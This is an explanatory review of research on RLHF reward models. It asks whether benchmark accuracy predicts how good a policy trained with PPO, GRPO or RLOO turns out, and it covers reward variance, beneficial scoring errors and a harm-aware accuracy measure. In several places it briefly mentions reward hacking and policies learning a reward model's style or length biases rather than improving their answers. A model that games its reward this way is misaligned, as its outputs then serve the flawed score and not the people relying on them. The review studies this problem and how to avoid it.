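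One possible reason for the levelling-off is that Malik and colleagues reported, for each reward model, the score of the best checkpoint across several training settings. A policy that peaked early and then got worse would be scored at its peak, which hides some of the damage a poor reward model can do. A developer who can't test many checkpoints might see larger differences between reward models.

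Another possible reason is that the starting model, the prompts and the preference data together, rather than the reward model, limited how much either PPO or DPO could improve these nine test scores. A version of the same policy trained with DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data averaged 60.3, almost the same as the PPO policies.

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) paired ten reward models with ten starting policies, all based on Llama 2 7B. They varied quality by changing the amount of training data and used GPT-4 to grade the final policies' answers to StackExchange questions. They found a similar plateau, with more accurate reward models giving better policies only up to a threshold.

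Lu and colleagues think the reward models had trouble judging the policies' own answers. Their best reward model did well on ordinary test pairs but disagreed with people on 35% to 40% of comparisons between answers from two of the policies. People also often disagree with one another about close comparisons, which makes that rate less concerning. A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues removed the prompts that had produced these disagreements and repeated the training, and the resulting policy was significantly better despite learning from fewer prompts.

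### Reward models that don't match the policy

The other five reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment did worse, despite high benchmark scores. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model. The clearest comparison is between two reward models with the same data and training settings but different starting models:

| Reward model started from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
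|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT (same as the policy) | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based reward model had the higher benchmark score and was better at selecting answers. As a training signal it was almost useless, raising the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A second reward model with the same listed recipe raised it by 1.7. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained. (The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

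Despite their names, both starting models descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into units. They differ only in their later training. If that mismatch is enough to ruin a reward model for PPO, a developer can't assume two models are compatible just because they belong to the same family.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why this happens. They did find that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model or its relatives. In best-of-16, every answer comes from the same policy, so a bias towards Llama's style has little effect on which one is chosen. PPO, however, could change the policy's style to raise its scores without making its answers more correct. Another possible explanation is that a reward model's scores may vary widely over one policy's answers but hardly at all over another's. *What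 Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that such low variation can slow training. The RewardBench 2 experiments don't test either explanation directly.

The remaining two reward models started from Tülu but were trained on the Skywork dataset, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Their policies averaged 57.0 and 58.5, below all nine policies in the matching group. These reward models were also mediocre at best-of-16, averaging 50.0 and 49.2, so they may have been worse at the tasks. But one reward model in the matching group averaged 48.0 at best-of-16 and produced a policy that averaged 60.2, which suggests that the prompts made a difference.

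Ivison and colleagues had already found that the choice of training prompts can matter a lot. When they used GSM8K's training questions as the PPO prompts, their best policy's score on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. This gain required one of the 70-billion-parameter reward models. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results on prompts from outside UltraFeedback, perhaps because it hadn't learned to judge them. In a later run with a Llama 3 policy, adding maths and coding prompts reduced the policy's overall average from 65.8 to 58.9, below its pre-PPO average of 61.3.

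Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model instead of downloading a high-scoring one. They recommend using the high-scoring model's training data and settings, but starting from the developer's own policy and including the kinds of prompt that PPO will use. For best-of-n sampling, they consider it reasonable to use a high-scoring reward model as it is. The advice on matching base models rests on one policy and three mismatched reward models from a single alternative starting point, so the experiment needs repeating with other model families. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatch isn't always a problem, because their better test designs still predicted PPO results in maths for 14 public reward models from a variety of developers.

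### Why selecting answers is easier to predict than training

A reward model's task in best-of-n is almost the same as its task on the benchmark. It picks the best of four answers on RewardBench 2 and the best of 16 in best-of-16. The policy doesn't change, and every reward model can judge the same answers. Ivison and colleagues gave every reward model the same answers in their comparison, so any difference in results came from the reward models' scores.

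The outcome of training also depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty, the prompts and the choice of checkpoint, and the policy's answers change as it learns. PPO uses the size of the gaps between reward scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. It can also move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-16 does, until the policy produces answers unlike any on the benchmark.

Random errors also have different effects in best-of-n and PPO. In best-of-n, a scoring mistake can determine which answer the user sees. In PPO, each update averages over many answers, so mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel. Suppose a policy can solve a problem with or without checking its work, and checking makes the answer one point better on average. A reward model that adds random error with a standard deviation of two points to every score ranks a pair of these answers correctly only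 64% of the time. A reward model with a standard deviation of one point does so 76% of the time, so it is clearly better for choosing between two answers.

Now suppose PPO compares the average score of 100 checked answers with that of 100 unchecked ones. Even with the larger error, the checked answers have the higher average more than 99.9% of the time, so the policy would learn to check its work with either reward model. This could explain why reward models with benchmark scores of 50 and 68 produce almost equal policies, although Malik and colleagues didn't measure how random their reward models' errors were.

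Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a reward model adds half a point to every answer that uses a certain style, the average over 100 answers still includes that bonus, and PPO can keep pushing the policy towards that style. An accuracy score counts both kinds of error in the same way. It may therefore be lowered by random errors that PPO can tolerate, yet fail to reveal a small bias that repeated updates build into the policy.

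The same problem may affect newer reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of such models on RewardBench 2 and PPE only weakly predicts the quality of policies trained with them. To find the biases that matter, tests must separate them from random error, for example by changing an answer's style but not its content. A short PPO run with the intended policy and prompts would be a more direct check, though it takes much more compute than scoring a benchmark.

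## Less accurate reward models that trained better policies

Higher accuracy no longer led to a better policy among the better reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reporting that the best policies come from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

### Reward models stopped partway through training

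The experiment uses the QA-FEEDBACK dataset from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The policy reads an ambiguous factual question and some reference passages, then writes a one-paragraph answer. Annotators marked the errors in such answers, and three kinds of reward model were trained on their marks. A relevance model passes or fails each part of a sentence, a factuality model passes or fails each sentence, and a completeness model scores the whole answer.

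Chen and colleagues stopped training these reward models at different points to get a range of accuracies. The reward models were all based on Longformer, a small language model built to read long texts. The researchers then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models. The largest size they used has about 770 million parameters. They used three other reward models to judge the results.

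| Task | Reward model's training steps | Reward model accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

They report that the best policy on every task and at every policy size came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They show the results as three-dimensional surface plots, with no table of policy scores, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

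Their main explanation is that very accurate reward models overfit. This can't be right in the usual sense, because an overfitted reward model would do worse on held-out data, and they measured accuracy on held-out data. They may mean that a reward model can fit the starting policy's answers too closely and then misjudge the different answers the policy writes later. That is possible, but they leave testing it to future work.

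They also compared the rewards that the best and the most accurate reward models gave during T5-small's training. On relevance, the best model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. Its rewards were higher but less variable on factuality, and lower but more variable on completeness. It's hard to find a common cause for these differences, and the paper's discussion contradicts the factuality result by describing those rewards as more varied.

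### Luck, judges and competing rewards

The judges that Chen and colleagues call independent are probably Wu and colleagues' Longformer reward models, because the accuracies reported for both match to the decimal. If so, the judges were trained on the same annotators' labels as the reward models under test and are likely to share those models' mistakes. Some of these mistakes follow a pattern. When Wu and colleagues checked 20 cases in which their relevance model disagreed with an annotator, all 20 concerned background information.

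Shared mistakes don't explain the paradox, though. They ought to help the most accurate reward models, which are the closest copies of the judges.

Luck is a more plausible explanation, since the paper's settings list a single random seed. Suppose each task had ten reward models and only chance separated the resulting policies. The best policy would come from one of the eight models in the middle of the accuracy ranking 80% of the time. This would happen in all nine combinations of task and policy size about 13% of the time if the nine were independent, and more often if they weren't. A peak in the middle is therefore weak evidence that accuracy does harm. Chen and colleagues also stopped any run whose KL divergence passed a threshold, which may have left some policies with less training than others.

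The way they varied accuracy also matters, because a half-trained reward model can differ from a finished one in leniency as well as accuracy. For relevance and factuality, the policy received a fixed bonus for each segment that passed and an equal penalty for each that failed. A reward model that passes too many segments therefore also rewards length, while an equally accurate one that fails too many discourages it.

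The policy that scores highest on one measure is also not necessarily the best overall. Wu and colleagues showed that the three rewards compete. When they removed the factuality reward from training, the share of segments that their relevance model passed rose from 52% to 72%, but the share of sentences that their factuality model passed fell from 83% to 64%.

Wu and colleagues' own results support the milder claim that a policy can learn something useful from an inaccurate reward model. One of their reward models, trained on comparisons of whole answers, ranked only 57.2% of held-out pairs correctly. Human evaluators still found far fewer factual errors in answers from the policy trained with it than in those from the starting policy, but more irrelevant or repetitive text. One would expect this if many of the reward model's errors were random and averaged out during training.

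Work with larger models gives little sign that stronger reward models produce worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. The policy trained with the smallest mostly learned to write longer answers. However, reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't always produce policies with higher ArenaHard scores. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which takes Chen and colleagues' paper as one of its starting points, found that correct rewards beat every alternative tested, for both model families and on all tasks.

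### Why the spacing of the scores matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by a group at Princeton University, makes a better case that accuracy isn't enough. Its argument rests on reward variance, which is the average squared difference between each answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers the policy would write to a given prompt.

Suppose a policy answers the question about soft-boiled eggs in one of three ways. It recommends six minutes 30% of the time, ten minutes 69% of the time and an hour 1% of the time. Reward models P and Q both rank the three answers correctly, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. If the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, the policy gradient pushes that number up or down by

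push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

| Answer | Probability | Score from P | Push from P | Score from Q | Push from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 30% | 1.00 | +0.379 | 1.00 | +0.010 |
| Ten minutes | 69% | −0.80 | −0.371 | 0.98 | +0.010 |
| One hour | 1% | −1.00 | −0.007 | −1.00 | −0.020 |

With P, the policy quickly learns to give the six-minute answer over the ten-minute one. With Q, it learns to avoid the one-hour answer, which it hardly ever gave, while the six-minute and ten-minute answers become more likely at almost the same rate. The gap between those two answers grows over a thousand times faster under P. The reward variance is 0.68 for P and 0.04 for Q, and nearly all of Q's variance comes from the rare one-hour answer. Best-of-n sampling would always select the same answer with either reward model.

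### The flat objective

The Princeton group's central theorem puts a lower limit on how long training takes. Choose any amount by which the average reward on a prompt should rise. The time needed is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average covers the training prompts and uses the starting policy's answers. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. By this formula, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to any measure of reward, including the gold reward, even though the policy trains only on the proxy.

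The proof builds on a result from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The gradient for a prompt is an average over possible answers. Each answer contributes its score minus the mean score, multiplied by the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely. If nearly everything the policy writes gets about the same score, nearly all of these contributions are close to zero, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for it. The exact bound is

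size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the network responds to its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which is the square root of the reward variance. Nothing in the bound depends on how good the answers are. A policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as little guidance as one whose answers are all excellent.

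A small gradient at the start doesn't guarantee slow training, because the gradient might grow after a few steps. The new part of the proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. The objective is therefore nearly flat in a region around the starting policy. While the policy crosses that region, its answers barely change, so their quality can't change much by any measure.

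The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Razin and colleagues had already found that poor sampling wasn't the whole problem, using small classification tasks in which they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the examples with low reward variance, while supervised training fit them quickly.

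### A perfect ranking can be a slow teacher

Two further theorems in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* follow from this one. They cover the simplified kind of policy used in the egg example, which has a separate number for each answer.

One theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with a very inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly, but its scores fall within an interval of width 1/T. Training time is then at least proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks only about 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet the policy improves quickly, provided that it already sometimes writes the good answer, because that answer scores far above the rest.

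The full theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies, so reward models that train a policy quickly and ones that train it slowly exist at nearly every level of accuracy. It shows that a less accurate reward model can train a policy faster, but not how often this happens, and the group stresses that accuracy still protects against reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper from the same group, argues that some wrong scores can even speed training up. A developer could also undo the squeezing by multiplying all the scores by a large number. That wouldn't help Q, whose scores already span the full range, but only because of an answer that the policy almost never gives.

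The other theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different one of two good answers to a prompt, and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never writes the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first, and hardly at all from the other. The reverse is true of a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never writes the first, even if both policies start with the same average gold reward. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't capture this dependence.

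### Training on the proxy against training on the gold reward

To test the theory, the Princeton group used a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They relabelled the UltraFeedback comparisons with ArmoRM, then trained five proxy reward models, replacing between none and all of the original answer pairs with pairs written by the policy. They also made a sixth reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

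| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy-written pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, three times for each reward model. The shrunken gold reward raised the true gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the proxies even raised the gold score faster than the gold reward itself did. The gap was larger when they repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that had first been trained on UltraFeedback answers.

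The proxies led because they raised the gold score faster early on. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. Accurate reward models also tended to reach any given gold score at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy, so they would have looked better in a plot of quality against KL divergence, like those of Gao and colleagues. Developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts, and under a fixed budget speed can decide which policy is better. But these runs were short. An epoch here covers only half of the 8,284 prompts, so the proxy's lead over the gold reward lasted about one full pass.

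Part of that lead also comes from how the group put the scores on a common scale. They collected ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. This sets the total variance to 1, so each reward variance in the table is a share of that model's total. For the gold reward, 26% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt and 74% is between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores whatever the policy writes. RLOO compares answers to the same prompt, so the variance between prompts cancels out. After the rescaling, the gaps between answers to the same prompt were therefore about a third smaller under the gold reward than under the proxy trained entirely on the policy's own answers.

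The group tried another scale in one repeat with the smaller policy, dividing each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt. The original reward variance still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in the reward used for training. Its correlation with the gain in gold reward was only 0.28, compared with 0.41 on the usual scale.

### How well variance predicts the gold reward

Across the six reward models in the main experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one epoch and at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. With six models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation is about 0.07 to 0.98.

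Only the sixth reward model, which the group built to be accurate and slow, separates variance from accuracy. Among the five trained proxies, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers have a correlation of 0.999 and rank the proxies in the same order, so a developer choosing among those five would have done equally well with either measure. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers would have misled them, since it was highest for the proxy with the lowest variance and the worst accuracy on the policy's own answers. For ordinary reward models, then, the experiment mostly supports measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers.

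The group repeated the experiment three times with a smaller policy. One of these repeats used a different gold reward, and another used a policy that had been trained on UltraFeedback. The correlations between reward variance and the gold gain were 0.41, 0.39 and 0.26, compared with 0.83 in the main experiment. The correlation was lowest where the five proxies had nearly equal variances, so variance could do little to distinguish them. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gold gain than variance alone did in all four experiments, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94. That fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy determines whether it moves in a good direction.

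### Four public reward models and six policies

In another set of runs, the group tested whether different policies need different reward models. They trained six policies for two epochs with each of four public reward models, which had widely spaced RewardBench scores. Three policies had about 1 billion parameters and three had about 3 billion. The table shows the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

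| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

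For the 1-billion-parameter policies, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for one Llama policy and the worst for the other. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score, produced the largest gain for all three larger policies, though the four results for the last policy are too close to separate. Choosing GRM-Llama-3.2-3B by its RewardBench score would have worked well for four of the six policies.

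RM-Gemma-2B had low accuracy but the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it always produced the largest gain in its own score, but the lowest or second lowest gain in gold reward. With Pythia-2.8B, for example, its own score rose by 0.583 and the gold score by 0.094. High variance makes the policy learn faster from the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones.

### Whether normalising the scores solves the problem

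Multiplying every score by the same number raises the reward variance, but it does little else to help with a prompt whose scores are close together. The Princeton researchers point out that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from sampled answers is mostly noise, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise. In preliminary runs, rescaling didn't change their results.

Raising the learning rate has the same weakness. Adam already adjusts for the overall size of each update, but each update combines many prompts, and those with low variance still contribute very little. Razin and colleagues tried learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, where many prompts had low variance. The final training reward fell from 0.10 to between 0.01 and 0.05. A round of supervised training on good answers before reinforcement learning raised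 it to 0.54, because the policy then wrote some answers that deserved a higher score. Supervised training on only 1% of the examples, for 40% of the usual steps, gave 96% of that reward.

GRPO deals with the problem more fully because it rescales scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the egg example, a group of eight answers leaves out the one-hour answer 92% of the time. Within such a group, P and Q train the policy identically, because after the division Q's gap of 0.02 between six and ten minutes has the same effect as P's gap of 1.8. GRPO would also undo the shrinking in the Princeton group's perfectly accurate but slow reward model, which should then train a policy about as fast as the gold reward.

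The group didn't run that test. They used GRPO only with the four public reward models, and the best of those still varied between policies. They also appear to have drawn just two answers per prompt. With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring answer the same positive advantage and the lower-scoring answer the same negative advantage, however far apart their scores are. Only the accuracy of the reward model's ranking on the policy's own answers then matters.

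The objection therefore holds if the reward model correctly orders answers with close scores. But real reward models make errors, which don't shrink just because the answers are similar. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and true quality on a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, real differences make up 96% of the variance in the scores. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, they make up 20%. If everything is normally distributed, the reward model ranks 94% of pairs correctly on the first prompt and 65% on the second. Without the division, the second prompt has little influence on training. With it, both prompts count equally, so the mostly noisy scores on the second affect the policy as much as the more accurate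 scores on the first.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a matching bound, showing that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is at least proportional to 1 / (number of answers × reward variance). Halving the variance doubles this minimum error, and drawing twice as many answers reverses the increase.

Experiments with graded rewards mostly favour leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* used a Bradley–Terry reward model and found that omitting the division improved both the policy's win rates and the variety of its answers. Omitting it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which look alike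 after GRPO rescales them. In its test run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

Dropping the division isn't always safe, however. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. With standard GRPO, 76% of outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did in any of five runs, although accuracy fell by only about one point. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gave the highest accuracy and the most outputs in the right format, at 81%.

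Developers can also change which prompts the policy trains on. In one experiment, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) keeps a running estimate of how widely rewards vary on each prompt and samples prompts in proportion to that estimate, so it rarely picks prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

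## Reward errors that help, and a measure of accuracy that allows for them

An accuracy test counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April 2026, Shang and colleagues from the Princeton group show that some wrong scores don't affect training and a few speed it up. They use this result to modify the measure of reward model accuracy, then test whether the new measure better predicts which reward model will train the best policy.

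### How an answer gains probability

Their theory describes a softmax policy, which has one number, the logit, for each possible answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^logit. Raising one logit slightly shifts probability to that answer from all the others. This changes the average score in proportion to the answer's current probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average. Policy gradient training changes each logit in proportion to how much raising it would improve the average score, so the push is the same as in the egg example with reward models P and Q.

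Because probabilities must sum to one, even a positive push makes an answer more likely only if it exceeds the average push over the policy's answers. A good answer that the policy rarely writes can therefore lose probability to a worse one that it writes often.

A reward error is harmful if it pulls the policy towards a bad answer. In reward hacking, the bad answer scores higher than the best one. But a bad answer can also do harm when it scores lower than the best one. If its score is above average and the policy already writes it often, the policy may settle on it for a long time before finding anything better.

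Other errors are benign. If a reward model puts two bad answers in the wrong order but scores both below average, the policy moves away from both. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first, because those answers contribute almost nothing to its updates, but overrating them may do serious damage later in training. The proof that the early effect is small covers only a limited training time, and the longer that time, the rarer the answers must be at the start, by a factor that grows exponentially.

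A beneficial error gives a mediocre answer too low a score, which keeps the policy from settling on it.

### A wrong score that speeds up training

Shang and colleagues illustrate this with five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1. In one version, the policy initially writes the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1.

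| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push | Score with error | Push with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.050 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.400 | −1 | −0.050 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.150 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the average push is +0.135. The best answer's push is smaller than that, so its probability falls while the mediocre answer's rises. With the error, the average push is −0.027, and the best answer's probability starts rising immediately.

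The policy trained on true rewards then stalls. Suppose it now writes the mediocre answer 97% of the time, the best 2% and the bad ones 1%. The average reward is 0.786, so the best answer's advantage has shrunk from 1 to about 0.21, and training pushes the policy toward it less than a tenth as strongly as before. The mediocre answer keeps a positive advantage until the bad answers together are less than a ninth as likely as the best one. Only around then, with nearly all the bad answers gone, can the best answer start to catch up.

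In the paper's simulations, the delay was longer when the best answer was rarer at the start, and this also happened when the researchers estimated gradients from sampled answers instead of computing them exactly. Choosing the rewards with the higher variance at the start would have been a mistake here, since the variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the error. The true rewards lose their variance during training, as the policy concentrates on one answer.

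### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 compares the time a policy needs to get close to the best possible reward under the true rewards with the time it needs when the mediocre answer wrongly gets the lowest score. The gap between the two can be made as large as one likes by making the best answer rare enough at the start. The theorem assumes

- a softmax policy with orthonormal features, which means that changing one answer's logit has no direct effect on any other logit
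- a single prompt, with one best answer, one mediocre answer and a group of equally bad ones
- exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

If p is the best answer's starting probability, the time under the true rewards is at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and the time with the error is at most another constant times 1/p. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer increases the ratio between these bounds by a factor of only 1.7, although the real gap may grow faster. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem applies only if the best answer's starting probability is below about one in a million. The simulations show a stall at a starting probability of 5%, so the effect doesn't depend on such rarity, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often it happens in practice.

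If the best answer has a probability of one in a million, an ordinary training run would also almost never sample it. When it isn't sampled and the reward model scores every other answer −1, the policy has nothing to learn from. Even if the best answer has a probability of 5%, a group of four sampled answers includes it only 19% of the time. Experiments with exact gradients don't show this drawback of scoring mediocre answers harshly, because exact gradients don't depend on sampling.

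The assumption about features matters more for language models, whose answers share words and weights. An answer to the egg question that recommends six minutes but forgets the cold rinse shares most of its text with the complete answer, so rewarding it should make the complete answer more likely too. Shang and colleagues prove that when two answers are similar enough in this sense, giving the mediocre one a low score can stop the policy from ever reaching the best one. The error that was beneficial is then harmful. When the features point in opposing directions, the stall under the true rewards gets longer and can be permanent. A developer would therefore need to know how training on one answer affects another before deciding whether an error helps, and the scores alone don't show this.

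Real training also combines many prompts in each update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies policies rewarded for matching their own most common answer, which is sometimes wrong. It concludes that wrong labels matter only when the errors in a batch push the shared weights in the same direction, and its measurements suggest that they mostly don't. An isolated error, helpful or harmful, may therefore have little effect. A habit of overrating competent but dull answers could have more, because it would recur across many prompts. However, the paper's training runs used only one model, and over the nine steps it measured, errors built up slightly faster than expected by chance.

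### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn the theory into a measure they call harm-aware accuracy. For each test prompt, they draw ten answers from the starting policy and average the reward model's scores for them. A comparison counts as correct if the rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or this average. If there are several rejected answers, each must meet this condition.

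Suppose a reward model's average score for the policy's own answers to the egg question is 0.5, and the test set contains three comparisons:

| Preferred answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Wrong | Correct |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Wrong | Wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is one in three and harm-aware accuracy is two in three. The harm-aware measure counts the second comparison as correct because training would make both answers less likely. It counts the third as an error because training would make the rejected answer more likely and the preferred one less likely.

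The measure captures only part of the theory. If the preferred answer in the second comparison were the best one available, pushing it down would do real damage, but the comparison would still count as correct. The measure also doesn't penalise a reward model for correctly giving a mediocre answer a high score, which causes the stall in the five-answer example. Preference data can't separate these cases because they record which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good.

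Harm-aware accuracy also depends on the policy. A strong policy raises the average, so more rejected answers fall below it and fewer errors count against the reward model. In the paper's test, harm-aware accuracy was 5 to 12 points higher than ordinary accuracy when the policy was Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, but within 0.4 points of it when the policy was the untuned Qwen3-1.7B Base.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

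To test the measure, the researchers trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. They repeated each combination three times. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward, both to judge the policies and to relabel the comparisons on which they measured accuracy. They normalised the scores in each batch so that differences in scale between reward models wouldn't affect the result.

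They report Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward, along with the regret from choosing the most accurate reward model. Regret here is the percentage of the best available gain that a developer would give up by making that choice, so lower is better. These values follow from the paper's published results:

| Starting policy | Ordinary accuracy: correlation / regret | Harm-aware accuracy: correlation / regret | Accuracy on RewardBench 2: correlation / regret |
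|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.13 / 26% | 0.29 / 0% | −0.24 / 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | −0.11 / 18% | 0.39 / 0% | −0.40 / 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B SFT | −0.21 / 16% | −0.19 / 22% | −0.89 / 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 0.34 / 3% | 0.34 / 3% | 0.18 / 6% |

Harm-aware accuracy had a clearly higher correlation than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies. For OLMo its correlation was barely higher and it led to a worse choice of reward model, and for Qwen the two measures ranked the reward models in the same order. Both zero regrets come from GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which had the highest harm-aware accuracy for both Llama policies and also trained them best. None of the correlations in the first two columns reaches the roughly 0.55 needed with 13 reward models.

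Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy was likely to write. This didn't consistently help, which suggests that errors on rare answers weren't the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2, relabelled with ArmoRM, was a worse guide for every policy. For OLMo, reward models with higher accuracy on the benchmark reliably produced worse policies. ArmoRM's biases don't seem to explain this, because the correlation is also about −0.89 when a GPT model judges the policies instead. The researchers attribute the benchmark's poor predictions to its prompts, which differ from those used in training.

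A reward model can be fairly accurate and still make a policy worse. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback comparisons correctly, the sixth-highest figure among the 13 reward models. It trained the best OLMo policy, but the smaller Llama policy it trained won only 0.9% of comparisons with its own starting point. Its harm-aware accuracy for that Llama policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that trained the same policy without such a failure. RewardBench 2 gave it a low score, but gave an even lower one to RM-Gemma-2B, which produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies.

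### Changing the prompts, the gold reward and the judge

The researchers repeated the test in three other settings and found that harm-aware accuracy still tended to predict better, though the size of the improvement varied widely. When they trained the smaller Llama policy on WildChat-IF, a different set of prompts, the correlation rose only from −0.27 to −0.15. When a GPT model compared each trained policy with its starting point, the correlation for the same Llama policy rose from 0.01 to 0.55, but for the other three policies it changed by 0.03 or less.

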